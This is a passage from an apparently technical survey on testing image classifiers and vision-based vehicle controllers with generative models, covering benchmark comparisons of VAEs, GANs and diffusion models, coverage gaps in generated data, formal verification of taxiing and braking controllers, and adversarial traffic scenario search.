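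Maryam and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model struggled on digits because it was trained on colour pictures and adapted poorly to small grey ones, so the weakness may belong to this model and not to diffusion in general. *AdvDiff* (2023) compared a diffusion attack with a GAN attack on MNIST zeros and ImageNet mushrooms, and in its sample images the GAN more often produced an image of the wrong class. These examples come from the developers of a diffusion method, so they show that a diffusion model can draw a convincing misclassified zero, but not how often it does.

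### Computing time against human time

Maryam and colleagues measured the average time to generate one image on a single graphics card. On MNIST, the VAE took 0.27 milliseconds and the GAN took 0.7. The diffusion model took between 1 and 2 seconds on every dataset. *GIFTbench* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes the benchmark's software, reports that the diffusion model is up to ten times slower than the other two. The measured times imply that it is at least 94 times slower, the figure for the GAN on ImageNet, and about 3,600 times slower than the VAE on MNIST.

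The diffusion model needs fewer rounds on most tasks, but that doesn't make up for its slowness. The next table gives the estimated computing time and human checking needed per usable test at the large step. The computing time is the average number of rounds, times 25 images, times the time per image, added up over all seeds and divided by the number of usable tests. It leaves out training, seed generation and running the classifier. The last three columns give the number of misclassified images people have to check for each usable test.

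| Task | Time, VAE | Time, GAN | Time, diffusion | Checked, VAE | Checked, GAN | Checked, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 s | 4 s | 78 min | 2.8 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| SVHN | 23 s | 10 s | 2.6 h | 8.3 | 5.5 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 s | 15 s | 26 min | 9.8 | 13.8 | 2.4 |
| Teddy bear | 1 s | 50 s | 10 min | 1.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Pizza | 1 s | 56 s | 12 min | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

On digits, the diffusion model takes more human time and more computing time. On CIFAR-10, it takes less human time but more computing time. It took about 16 hours to produce its 37 usable tests. The GAN could produce as many in about ten minutes by starting from about 740 seeds, but people would then have to check about 510 images instead of 87. If a tester pays people for each check, the diffusion model may be cheaper.

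Training times follow a different pattern. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion for ImageNet took 30 minutes, while training the GAN took 15 days. But the GAN had to learn a thousand classes, while Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model separately on teddy bears and pizzas. The 30 minutes also exclude the diffusion model's original training. On MNIST, fine-tuning the diffusion model took nearly 7 hours, compared with 6 minutes to train the VAE and 9 minutes to train the GAN.

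### Differences that the shared search doesn't remove

The VAE's seeds were encoded test images, while the GAN and the diffusion model started from sampled vectors, so only the VAE's seeds had reliable labels and reconstruction errors. The VAE had to start from test images because it was unconditional, and a random vector would have had no expected class. With a conditional VAE like the one Byun and colleagues built, all three generators could start from sampled vectors with requested labels.

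Nobody rated the seeds, so when people reject a result whose seed was already unreadable, the rejection still counts against the search. This may partly explain the low yields on SVHN.

The validity figures aren't comparable between tasks either. An assessor who sees a cup where there should be a teddy bear can choose "another real-world object", so the image is presumably still valid for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. There is no such option for a distorted digit. The final count of preserved labels is a safer comparison, although it depends heavily on the class. At the large step, assessors still saw a pizza in 86 per cent of the diffusion model's valid pizza images, but a teddy bear in only 56 per cent of its valid teddy bear images. The benchmark's two classes are too few to tell which result is more typical of ImageNet.

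Each family also includes much better and worse models than the ones in the benchmark. For the three small datasets, Maryam and colleagues used a conditional version of DCGAN, an early GAN. Human assessors confirmed 5 of the 69 apparent failures it produced on CIFAR-10. When Merabishvili and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with a style-based GAN and no truncation, assessors confirmed 13 of 25 apparent failures. The studies used different searches, and automatic checks had already discarded most of the style-based GAN's seeds. Still, the gap suggests that the benchmark's CIFAR-10 result reflects the use of DCGAN as much as it reflects GANs in general.

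The same applies to VAEs. Kang and colleagues' very deep VAE preserved far more of the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet photographs than a simple one did, and the VQ-VAE in Duan and colleagues' LATTE kept ImageNet images close to their seeds. The 14 recognisable teddy bears are therefore weak evidence that autoencoders are unsuitable for photographs.

### Newer comparisons on ImageNet

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) removed some of these differences in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*. They tested three ImageNet classifiers on ten classes and started every method from a sampled image. They compared their own tool, HyNeA, with Mimicry and with GIFTbench, the software name for the benchmark's search on Stable Diffusion 1.5. HyNeA uses a class-conditional diffusion model for ImageNet instead of a general text-to-image model, and Mimicry uses a style-based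 GAN. GIFTbench supports only two of the ten classes, again teddy bears and pizzas.

HyNeA attaches a trainable copy of some of the diffusion model's layers to the unchanged model, instead of searching over latent vectors. For each test, it follows gradients from the classifier back through the whole image generation process and adjusts the copy until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. A second loss term penalises changes to the pixels, which keeps the result close to the starting image. Computing the gradients requires access to the classifier's internals, which the other two methods don't need.

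Twenty people rated the images for realism and said whether the original class was present. The range of times covers the averages for the three classifiers.

| Method | Generator | Images rated | Label kept | Realism, 0 to 1 | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | Style-based GAN | 20 | 29% | 0.39 | 109–121 |
| GIFTbench | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4 | 46% | 0.44 | 190–213 |
| HyNeA | Diffusion model for ImageNet | 20 | 79% | 0.75 | 64–98 |

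The two diffusion methods, HyNeA and GIFTbench, differ more from each other than GIFTbench does from Mimicry. Using a diffusion model is therefore not enough to explain HyNeA's result, and its pixel penalty and use of gradients probably contributed. But GIFTbench's score comes from only four images, two of each class, so its position between the other two is very uncertain. The comparison included no VAE, and Weissl and colleagues changed Mimicry by replacing its objectives with HyNeA's and limiting it to 2,700 classifier runs, compared with 15,000 in its original evaluation.

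The study also shows how much some searches depend on conditioning. On CelebA faces, Mimicry changed the targeted answer, such as whether the person wears glasses, in 1 per cent of cases, GIFTbench in 47 per cent and HyNeA in all of them. Mimicry needs to blend in a second image that has the target attribute, and Weissl and colleagues attribute its failure to the lack of a class it could request to get one.

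They also estimated how long Mimicry's search would take with their diffusion models in place of the GANs. On ImageNet, a test would take about 1,150 seconds instead of about 113, roughly ten times as long. On faces, it would take 1,261 seconds instead of 52, about 24 times as long. The gap on ImageNet is much smaller than in the 2024 benchmark, where the diffusion model took 94 times as long per image as the GAN, so how much slower diffusion is depends strongly on the models and how they are run.

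## What the generator cannot produce

A confirmed failure counts against a classifier no matter what the generator leaves out. A run without failures counts in its favour only for the kinds of image that the generator can make. Four problems separate those images from the ones the classifier will process in use:

- Training can drop variety. The training digits include 7s with a crossbar, but the generator draws only plain ones.
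- The decoder can lose detail. The generator draws the crossbar but smooths away the rough edge that the pen left.
- The generator can draw things that don't exist. Its output has to change gradually, so between 0s and 7s it also draws shapes that nobody writes.
- The training data can lack a condition. None of the people who wrote the digits used a crossbar, so neither the generator nor the classifier has ever processed one.

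### Measuring dropped variety

*Mode coverage* is how much of the variety in real data a generator can reproduce. FID is a poor measure of mode coverage because it combines realism and variety in one number. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* measures the two separately. It runs 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through VGG-16, an image-recognition network, and treats each image's features as a point in space. It then places a sphere around each generated image that reaches its third-nearest generated neighbor. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere placed the same way around the real images.

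BigGAN had a good FID but very low recall for lemons and broccoli. Photographs of lemons don't vary much, so the distance between the real and generated sets stays small even if the generator misses most of the variation.

Recall can also overstate how much of the real data the generator covers. Suppose each image has only one feature value and each generated image's sphere extends to its nearest generated neighbour. The generated images lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the real ones at 0.5, 2.2, 6 and 6.5. Every sphere has a radius of 1, so two of the four real images are inside and recall is 50 per cent. Now suppose the generator also produces a stray image at 9. Its nearest neighbour is at 3, so its sphere runs from 3 to 15 and contains both remaining real images. Recall rises to 100 per cent, although the generator still produces nothing close to them.

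*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) uses a coverage score that avoids this problem. Its spheres surround the real images, and the score is the percentage of spheres that contain a generated image. In the example, the score is 50 per cent with or without the stray image.

A tester also needs to know what the generator leaves out. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a network to label each pixel as one of 336 kinds of object, then compared the area of each kind in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. For bedrooms, StyleGAN matched the real images much better than two older GANs but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

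Bau and colleagues then took real photographs that contained the missing objects and looked for the closest image that the generator's later layers could make. The whole generator can't make anything that those layers can't make. The reconstructions mostly had no large figures, although the researchers had expected distorted ones, and the rest of the scene looked normal. Human raters are unlikely to notice this kind of gap, because each picture is realistic. If a generator of street scenes had the same gap, a pedestrian detector could pass every test because the images would contain hardly any pedestrians.

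### Training a classifier on generated images

Another way to measure coverage is to train a new classifier only on generated images and test it on real ones. If the generator has left out much of the variety in real images, the classifier will do badly. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) replaced every ImageNet training photograph with a generated image of the same class. VQ-VAE-2 uses a learned codebook, like the generators in ARGUS and LATTE. Truncation in BigGAN-deep redraws any latent number outside a fixed range, so a narrower range gives less varied images.

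| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.1% | 2.5 |
| VQ-VAE-2, reconstructions of real photographs | 69.9% | 8.7 |
| VQ-VAE-2, new images | 54.8% | 38.1 |
| BigGAN-deep, limit 1.5 | 42.7% | 11.8 |
| BigGAN-deep, limit 1.0 | 39.1% | 7.4 |
| BigGAN-deep, limit 0.5 | 15.7% | 14.4 |
| BigGAN-deep, limit 0.2 | 5.1% | 20.8 |

VQ-VAE-2's new images have a much worse FID than BigGAN-deep's but are better training data, so a tester who chose between the two generators by FID would probably choose the one with less variety. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) similarly found that VAEs make poorer images than GANs but are less prone to mode collapse.

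VQ-VAE-2 loses only about 3 points when it reconstructs real photographs, and another 15 when it generates new images with the same decoder. A test tool that starts from encoded photographs therefore gets much of its variety from those photographs, as long as the decoder is good.

Accuracy varied by class, and the classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised none of the real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas in the validation set. Tests made with that generator would be weak evidence about how any classifier handles real balloons. The score is an imperfect measure of what a generator cannot produce, because wrong labels and visual artefacts also lower it. Ravuri and Vinyals also point out that a generator that had memorised the training set would score as well as real data.

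### Newer generators and rare classes

Better-looking images haven't solved the problem. Adamkiewicz and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, using 200 ImageNet classes. When the prompt was only the class name, newer models followed prompts better but were generally worse sources of training data. Many of the models that were poor sources produced only a narrow range of attractive pictures. Networks trained to locate objects showed the same trend. Their average precision on real photographs was 20.2 after training on real images, 11.9 with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), 6.5 with Flux (2024), and 3.1 with Qwen-Image (2025).

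Detailed prompts, written from real photographs, recovered part of the missing variety. The study did not fine-tune the models. Some test generators are fine-tuned on the tester's own data, which may recover more. Diffusion models trained on a single dataset also lose variety. In *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025), a measure of the spread within each class was 2.09 for real ImageNet photographs and 1.17 for generated ones.

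Generators have the most trouble with rare classes. In *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, Rangwani (2024) trained several GANs on datasets with a few common classes and many rare ones. The GANs either produced images with little variety or left out classes. FID sometimes failed to reveal these problems, even when Rangwani computed it separately for each class. For some classes in a dataset of nature photographs, it ranked repetitive or damaged images above varied ones. Computing FID with features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, corrected the order.

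Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025) found in *CORAL* that diffusion models also generate poorer and less varied images of rare classes, because the model's internal codes for rare and common classes overlap and features leak from one to the other. Both the shortage of images and the imbalance between classes contribute. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) shows generated images of rare classes clustering around the training images. Such images are nearly useless as tests, because the classifier has usually learned the training images they resemble.

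### Detail that the decoder loses

Every image from Stable Diffusion or Flux passes through the decoder of an autoencoder. To measure how much this degrades images, Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through three of these autoencoders, trained classifiers on the results and tested them on untouched photographs. They repeated this with filtered images that kept only fine detail or only coarse structure.

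| Images used | No autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Flux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 73.0% | 70.5% | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| Fine detail only | 51.6% | 37.6% | 37.1% | 37.7% |
| Coarse structure only | 64.5% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 63.4% |

Accuracy on full images hardly falls, but a classifier given only fine detail loses about 14 points. A tester using one of these decoders can examine how a classifier responds to shapes and layout, but not reliably how it responds to surface grain or a hairline crack. Byun and colleagues' runway images had the same weakness.

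### Bridges between classes

A generator also makes images that have no real counterpart, and for some generators this is unavoidable. A set is *connected* if it doesn't fall into separate pieces. The bell curve gives every latent vector some probability, so the latent space is connected. A neural network is a continuous function, so it maps connected sets to connected sets. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) concludes that a GAN cannot correctly model data that lie on separate manifolds. If a GAN draws both 0s and 7s, some path of latent vectors leads from a 0 to a 7, and the image changes continuously along it. If real 0s and 7s form separate sets, part of that path decodes to images that are neither.

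The size of this bridge depends on how steep the generator is. Let L be the most that the image can change per unit of movement in the latent space:

$$\|G(z)-G(z')\| \le L\,\|z-z'\|$$

If the two classes are at least a distance D apart, the latent vectors for one must be at least D/L away from those for the other. Everything in between decodes to the bridge. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, limit how small this region can be with a theorem about the bell curve: among all regions with a given probability, one with a flat boundary has the least probability along its edge. The thinnest possible bridge is therefore a flat slab through the origin. If the generator draws both classes equally often, the share of images on the bridge is at least

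$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2L}\right) - 1$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With D = 10 and L = 10, at least 38 per cent of the images lie on the bridge. With L = 100 the minimum is 4 per cent, and with L = 1,000 it is 0.4 per cent. Even 0.4 per cent matters in testing, because Byun and colleagues found valid failures in only 0.22 per cent of their random digits. A search that rewards uncertainty will also tend to head for the bridge, where the classifier has no right answer to give.

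With more classes, the generator has to form more bridges between them. Tanielian and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about how the classes divide the latent space, precision falls towards zero as the number of classes grows if the generator's steepness stays fixed. In a two-dimensional experiment with 25 well-separated classes, precision came close to zero.

Training a steeper generator is difficult. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculate the steepness needed to reproduce two equally common bell-shaped clusters exactly. If each has standard deviation σ and their centres are a distance d apart, then

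$$L \ge \sigma\, e^{d^2/8\sigma^2}$$

When σ = 1, the generator's steepness must be at least 7.4 if the centres are 4 apart, and at least about 270,000 if they are 10 apart. Many GANs, including BigGAN and StyleGAN2, limit steepness to keep training stable.

Of the three generators Salmona and colleagues trained on two such clusters, the VAE produced both clusters but also filled the gap between them. The GAN left the gap nearly empty but missed parts of the clusters. When they forced the GAN's steepness below 1, it produced only one cluster. Allowing a greater steepness let it produce both but made it more prone to collapse. Filling the gap and losing variety are therefore partly alternatives, and a tester who picks a generator with few unreal images may get one that omits part of the data.

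The diffusion model avoided both problems, probably because it applies its network many times, which can make the whole process very steep even if each step is gentle. But on MNIST's 3s and 7s, it generated the two digits in the wrong proportions.

These results matter only if real classes are separate, which Salmona and colleagues consider an open question for natural images. GANs generate faces well, which suggests that face images form one connected set. Even MNIST's 3s and 7s were less clearly separated than the artificial clusters. Conditional generators need fewer bridges, because the label can switch without passing through intermediate values. They may still need bridges within a class. Tanielian and colleagues give the example of ImageNet's "bubble" class, whose photographs have little in common. A tool that mixes the codes of two classes, such as Mimicry, creates intermediate images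 on purpose.

A tester can also use steepness to detect bridges. A generator with few bridge images crosses the gap within a short distance in latent space, so a small change to the latent vector there changes the image a lot. Tanielian and colleagues estimate steepness by making ten tiny random changes to a vector and measuring how much the image changes. The steepest MNIST samples included digits that looked like both a 0 and a 6. Discarding the steepest 20 per cent of samples raised precision from 91.2 to 93.3 per cent on MNIST and from 86.3 to 89.8 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, but recall fell by 1.9 and 3.3 points. Some of the discarded images were therefore probably unusual but realistic, the kind a tester would most like to keep.

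### Blind spots that the classifier shares

Byun and colleagues' method needs no data beyond the training set, which they present as an advantage. But because the generator and the classifier learn from the same data, they have the same gaps. If every photograph in the training set shows a dry road, the classifier may fail in snow, and the generator will never produce a snowy image that reveals the failure, however long the search runs.

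Coverage scores such as recall don't help either, because they compare generated images with a sample of real ones. If that sample comes from the same source as the training data, and both contain only dry roads, a generator that reproduces dry roads perfectly will have perfect recall.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) shows how misleading a test on generated images can be. A separate network could tell real images from generated ones with very high confidence. The study then trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with wrong ones. Anyone who selected models using only generated data would miss this classifier's poor performance on real images. Nobody would train a classifier this way by accident, but the result rules out any general guarantee that good performance on generated images carries over to real ones.

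### Are generated digits too easy?

Byun and colleagues don't discuss coverage, but their randomly generated MNIST digits allow a rough check. The classifier appeared to fail on 0.33 per cent of these, while it was wrong on 0.85 per cent of real validation digits. This suggests that the generator produces too few of the digits that are hard to classify.

The 0.33 per cent is slightly too low because it leaves out failures that the program discarded as near-duplicates. These could explain the whole difference only if the program discarded about 1,550 of 2,550 failures. That is unlikely unless the distance threshold was large, because two random vectors of 32 numbers are typically about 8 apart. The paper doesn't give the threshold. Removing the invalid third of the failures widens the difference, though nobody checked the classifier's mistakes on real images for validity.

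The pattern is less clear for Fashion-MNIST. The classifier appeared to fail on 8.2 per cent of random images, more than its 7.3 per cent error on real ones, though the first figure falls to 5.7 per cent after the human check. So the inference is fairly strong for digits and weak for clothing. Adamkiewicz and colleagues similarly found that pictures from text-to-image models were relatively easy for classifiers trained on real photographs.

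### What a clean run can support

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 random images from a generator, people check the answers, and the classifier makes no mistakes. The error rate on such images is then below 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. To turn this into an error rate in use, let c be the share of real inputs that the generator covers:

$$e = c\,e_{\text{covered}} + (1-c)\,e_{\text{uncovered}}$$

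The table uses invented values to show which of the three numbers matters most.

| Share covered | Error, covered | Error, uncovered | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 0% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.35% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 100% | 5.1% |

If the generator covers 95 per cent of inputs and the classifier gets 20 per cent of the rest wrong, the true error rate is about eleven times the measured one. Nine in ten mistakes happen on inputs that the generator can't make, so removing every error on the inputs it can make would barely change the total. If the tester knows nothing about the uncovered inputs, the only safe assumption is that the classifier fails on all of them, which gives an error rate of 5.1 per cent.

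Recall can't simply replace c, because it measures the share of a dataset that falls near some generated image, whereas c is a share of real use. A real image also counts as covered if even one generated image is near it, however rarely the generator produces such images. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.05 per cent of dry scenes and 5 per cent of rainy ones. If 1 per cent of generated scenes are rainy, the measured error is about 0.1 per cent. If it rains in 10 per cent of real scenes, the true error is about 0.55 per cent, although the generator covers both kinds of weather.

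A search that finds no failures supplies no error rate, only some evidence that failures are hard to find in the region it searched.

### Closing the gaps

*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* proposes to remedy this by training several generators, each specialising in part of the data. In Tanielian and colleagues' comparison, this raised precision on MNIST from 91.2 to 93.4 per cent but lowered recall from 93.7 to 92.3. On Fashion-MNIST, precision rose by about a point and recall stayed the same. Several generators can therefore remove bridges without adding variety. Combining different types, such as a VAE and a GAN, might add some variety because they tend to fail in different ways, but they will still share the gaps in their training data.

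Filling that gap requires new data. A tester can train the generator on a broader collection than the classifier had, or start from a large pretrained model whose training data included pictures of snow. Rare cases also need enough weight in training, given Rodriguez and colleagues' finding about imbalance. Even with this data, the tester still has to think of requesting snow.

Real photographs are probably the best use of a limited labelling budget. The recall calculation identifies which real images lie outside the generated set, so a tester can run the classifier on those. If the classifier made 10 mistakes on 200 such images, its estimated error on them would be 5 per cent. With 95 per cent coverage, the overall estimate would be about 0.35 per cent, or about 0.55 per cent if the error on uncovered images were at the top of its 95 per cent confidence range. Testing more generated images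 couldn't reduce the uncertainty about the error on uncovered images.

A safety argument based on a clean run can include an error rate for random images from a named generator, along with the number of tests and how people checked the answers. To cover real use, it also needs an estimate of c from data collected where the system will operate, and test results on real inputs that the generator misses. The argument still doesn't cover conditions for which nobody has collected data, so developers should either exclude them from the system's permitted use or rely on another safeguard, such as a monitor that hands unfamiliar inputs to a person.

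## Testing and verifying controllers and driving systems through a generator

Testing on random images without finding a failure can only put an upper limit on the error rate. A *formal verifier*, a program that calculates with whole ranges of inputs at once, can prove that no latent vector in a chosen region causes a failure, provided the networks are small enough. Much of this work concerns controllers, networks that steer or brake a vehicle using camera images.

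### Failures without class labels

A controller outputs a number, such as a steering angle, and each action changes the next camera image. The tester can simulate the vehicle and check whether it leaves the road or hits something. This check only requires comparing positions, so nobody has to decide which class a generated image belongs to.

A tester can also check individual estimates, because a conditional generator can take a position as input instead of a class. If the tester requests the view from 3 metres right of the centre line and the network under test estimates 5 metres, the error is 2 metres. One bad estimate may do no harm if the next one corrects it, but small errors in the same direction can add up and take a vehicle off the road.

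Both checks depend on the image matching the requested position. If the generator produces the view from 5 metres instead, the network's correct estimate counts as an error, and in a simulation that estimate may steer the vehicle wrongly.

### One network from latent vector to action

If G is the generator and N is the system under test, N(G(z)) is also a neural network. It takes the latent coordinates z as input and returns N's outputs, and the generated image is one of its inner layers.

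An example shows why this helps a verifier. Suppose an image has two pixels, which the generator sets to z and 1 − z for a latent number z between 0 and 1. The system adds the pixels, so its output is always 1. A verifier given only each pixel's range, 0 to 1, can conclude only that the output lies between 0 and 2, because two white pixels would add up to 2. If the verifier also has the generator, it can split the range of z into halves, which tightens the bounds to 0.5 and 1.5, or into quarters, which tightens them to 0.75 and 1.25. Splitting is practical only with few inputs, because halving the range of each of four latent inputs gives 16 cases, while doing the same for 128 pixels gives 2^128.

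Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, attached a VAE's decoder to a Fashion-MNIST classifier in this way. They checked 20 properties that need no label because they compare the classifier's outputs with each other. For example, when the classifier answers "sneaker", it must score "sandal" higher than "shirt". They also wrote properties for DroNet, a network that flies a drone. These require the steering angle to stay within a set limit when DroNet estimates a low probability of collision.

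They tested the clothing properties with four *falsifiers*, which only look for violations, and three verifiers, which can also prove there are none. They ran each tool five times on each property. The decoder had two latent coordinates, each limited to the range −3 to 3, and a single hidden layer of 24 neurons, because some of the verifiers couldn't process anything more complex.

The falsifiers' violations looked like random noise without the decoder, but most bore some resemblance to clothing when it was used. The most successful falsifier found violations in 71 of its 100 attempts with the decoder, compared with 85 without. The researchers also report that a larger VAE could reconstruct the violations found with the decoder much better, but this is weak evidence because it relies on one VAE to assess another's images.

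No verifier proved any property for the classifier alone. With the decoder attached, one verifier completed 25 proofs. There were only 20 properties, so this count must include repeated runs. The proofs apply only to the clothing images that a 24-neuron decoder can generate from two numbers, which are crude and limited in variety.

### Proving that an aircraft stays on the runway

Byun and colleagues' VAE couldn't draw convincing runway images for a taxiing aircraft. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, had an easier job, because their controller uses grey images of only 8 by 16 pixels. From each image, it estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

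$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

The generator takes p, θ and two latent numbers that cover other differences in the view, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Katz and colleagues first trained an ordinary GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Most verifiers can't handle the GAN's design, so they then trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it. The simpler network only produced views from between the dashes when they trained it directly as a GAN.

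The proof works as follows:

1. Divide the possible values of p and θ into a grid of 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 in total.
2. For each cell, use the verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles over all positions and headings in the cell and all latent values between −0.8 and 0.8.
3. Apply the aircraft's equations of motion to these extremes to find every cell it could reach next.
4. Repeat this from the new cells. A starting cell is safe if no chain of cells leads from it off the runway.

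Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centre line from any starting position on the runway if its heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof is inconclusive for some cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards. The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so an inconclusive cell may still be safe, but in these cells the aircraft probably has no time to turn.

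### What the proof covers

The proof covers only the images that the small generator can make from latent values between −0.8 and 0.8. The latent values may change from frame to frame, so the proof covers every sequence of such images. It doesn't cover the larger GAN that the small generator imitates, or camera noise, rain or a different runway. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway.

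The proof does not cover all the images the generator can produce. The two latent values originally ranged from −1 to 1, but Katz and colleagues narrowed the range because images near its edges often had artefacts. Training drew both values uniformly from the original range, so the remaining square contains only 64 per cent of the draws.

Katz and colleagues measured what the generator misses by using the verifier's optimiser to find the closest image that the generator can make to each training image. The worst match differed from its training image by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This search is more thorough than comparing samples, but a close match doesn't extend the proof to the real image, because a controller can react strongly to small differences. The proof would have to include a margin of pixel changes around each generated image, which they leave to future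 work.

### From taxiing to emergency braking

The grid method becomes too pessimistic for larger networks. It computes the range of steering angles separately from the range of headings, so it pairs the largest heading with the largest steering angle even if they never occur together. It also rounds the result up to whole cells after every step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduces both errors by adding the equations of motion to the composed network and joining several time steps into one longer network. In the taxiing task, the grid method's computed region for where the aircraft ends up is 175 per cent larger than the new method's.

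They also introduced a harder task, in which a car must stop before it reaches an obstacle, and divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled the cells left undecided. Calculating forwards from the starting cell, with finer splitting where needed, proved 2,759 of them safe. Adding a backward calculation from the collision proved another 1,105 safe.

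| Generator | Verified by | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The result for the grey GAN is complete, but the GAN is a poor substitute for the camera. Its images have a structural similarity of only 0.449 to unseen camera frames, where 1 means identical. They roughly match the average brightness of the frames but don't preserve the structure of the scene.

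For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a *world model*, a network of about 29,000 parameters whose latent variables represent physical conditions such as lighting. A range of latent values then corresponds to a range of conditions that a person can name, which makes the proof easier to interpret. The world model's similarity score is 0.823, compared with 0.489 for a colour GAN with 3.86 million parameters. Part of this difference arises because the world model's training directly rewarded a high similarity score. Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the part of the controller that reads the image with a simpler network, so the colour proofs don't apply to the original controller. All the images come from a simulator, and nothing guarantees that the world model matches a real camera.

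A failure in a cell isn't always the controller's fault. With the strongest braking in this task, 7.93 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 25 metres to stop. If the obstacle is closer than that, no controller can prevent the crash.

### Searching a model of traffic

The same problem arises in traffic, where other vehicles can make a collision unavoidable. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) addresses it with STRIVE, a tool that tests *planners*, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. The planner receives the exact positions of other vehicles, so the generator produces paths instead of images.

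STRIVE's generator is a conditional VAE trained on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. The generator takes a street map and two seconds of past movement, and produces the next six seconds. Each vehicle has its own latent vector, which selects one of the futures that fit the vehicle's past, such as braking or turning left. The decoder turns the vectors into accelerations and passes them through a simple physical model of a car, so even an unlikely vector gives a path a car could follow.

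The search starts from a recorded scene and uses gradients to adjust the latent vectors of all the other vehicles. It minimises the sum of four terms:

$$L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{prior}} + L_{\text{init}} + L_{\text{coll}}$$

- L_adv is the squared distance between the planner's car and the other vehicles, weighted towards the vehicle and moment closest to a collision.
- L_prior penalises latent vectors that are unlikely given the map and the past.
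- L_init penalises moving away from the latent vectors of the recorded scene.
- L_coll penalises the other vehicles for hitting each other or leaving the road.

The weights in L_adv determine which vehicle causes the crash. If two vehicles are 2 and 5 metres from the planner's car at some moment, their weights are proportional to e^−2 and e^−5, or about 0.95 and 0.05 once normalised, so the search mainly pulls the nearer one towards the car. It also multiplies the nearer vehicle's L_prior and L_init penalties by 0.05, and the other vehicle's by 0.95. Rempe and colleagues relax the penalties because the training data contain no collisions, so a strict penalty would make crashes hard to produce. The vehicle that causes the crash is therefore the one least constrained to drive realistically.

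STRIVE can't compute gradients through the planner, so it includes the planner's car in the traffic model and keeps adjusting that car's latent vector to match the planner's real path. A scene with ten vehicles takes six to seven minutes.

### Filtering out unavoidable collisions

After finding a collision, STRIVE keeps the other vehicles on nearly the same paths and searches for a path that would have let the planner's car avoid the crash. If it finds none, it discards the scene. This filter is useful but inexact. The search may miss an escape that exists. It also uses the other vehicles' complete future paths, which a planner in traffic doesn't have, so some of the scenes that pass may still be unfair.

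Rempe and colleagues ran STRIVE on fewer than 500 scenes they had selected as likely to produce useful collisions. After the search, a rule-based planner crashed in 27.4 per cent of them, up from 1.2 per cent. STRIVE found a way to avoid 86.8 per cent of these crashes, so about 24 per cent of the scenes became usable tests.

STRIVE was also compared with a method that adjusts one vehicle's acceleration directly, without a learned model of traffic. In this comparison, the tested car repeated its recorded drive. STRIVE's attacking vehicles accelerated about half as hard as the other method's and left the drivable area in 10.8 per cent of scenes, compared with 16.5 per cent for the other method. The tested car could have avoided 83.5 per cent of STRIVE's collisions and 73.4 per cent of the other method's. The learned model therefore makes the traffic more plausible, but doesn't eliminate unrealistic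 driving.

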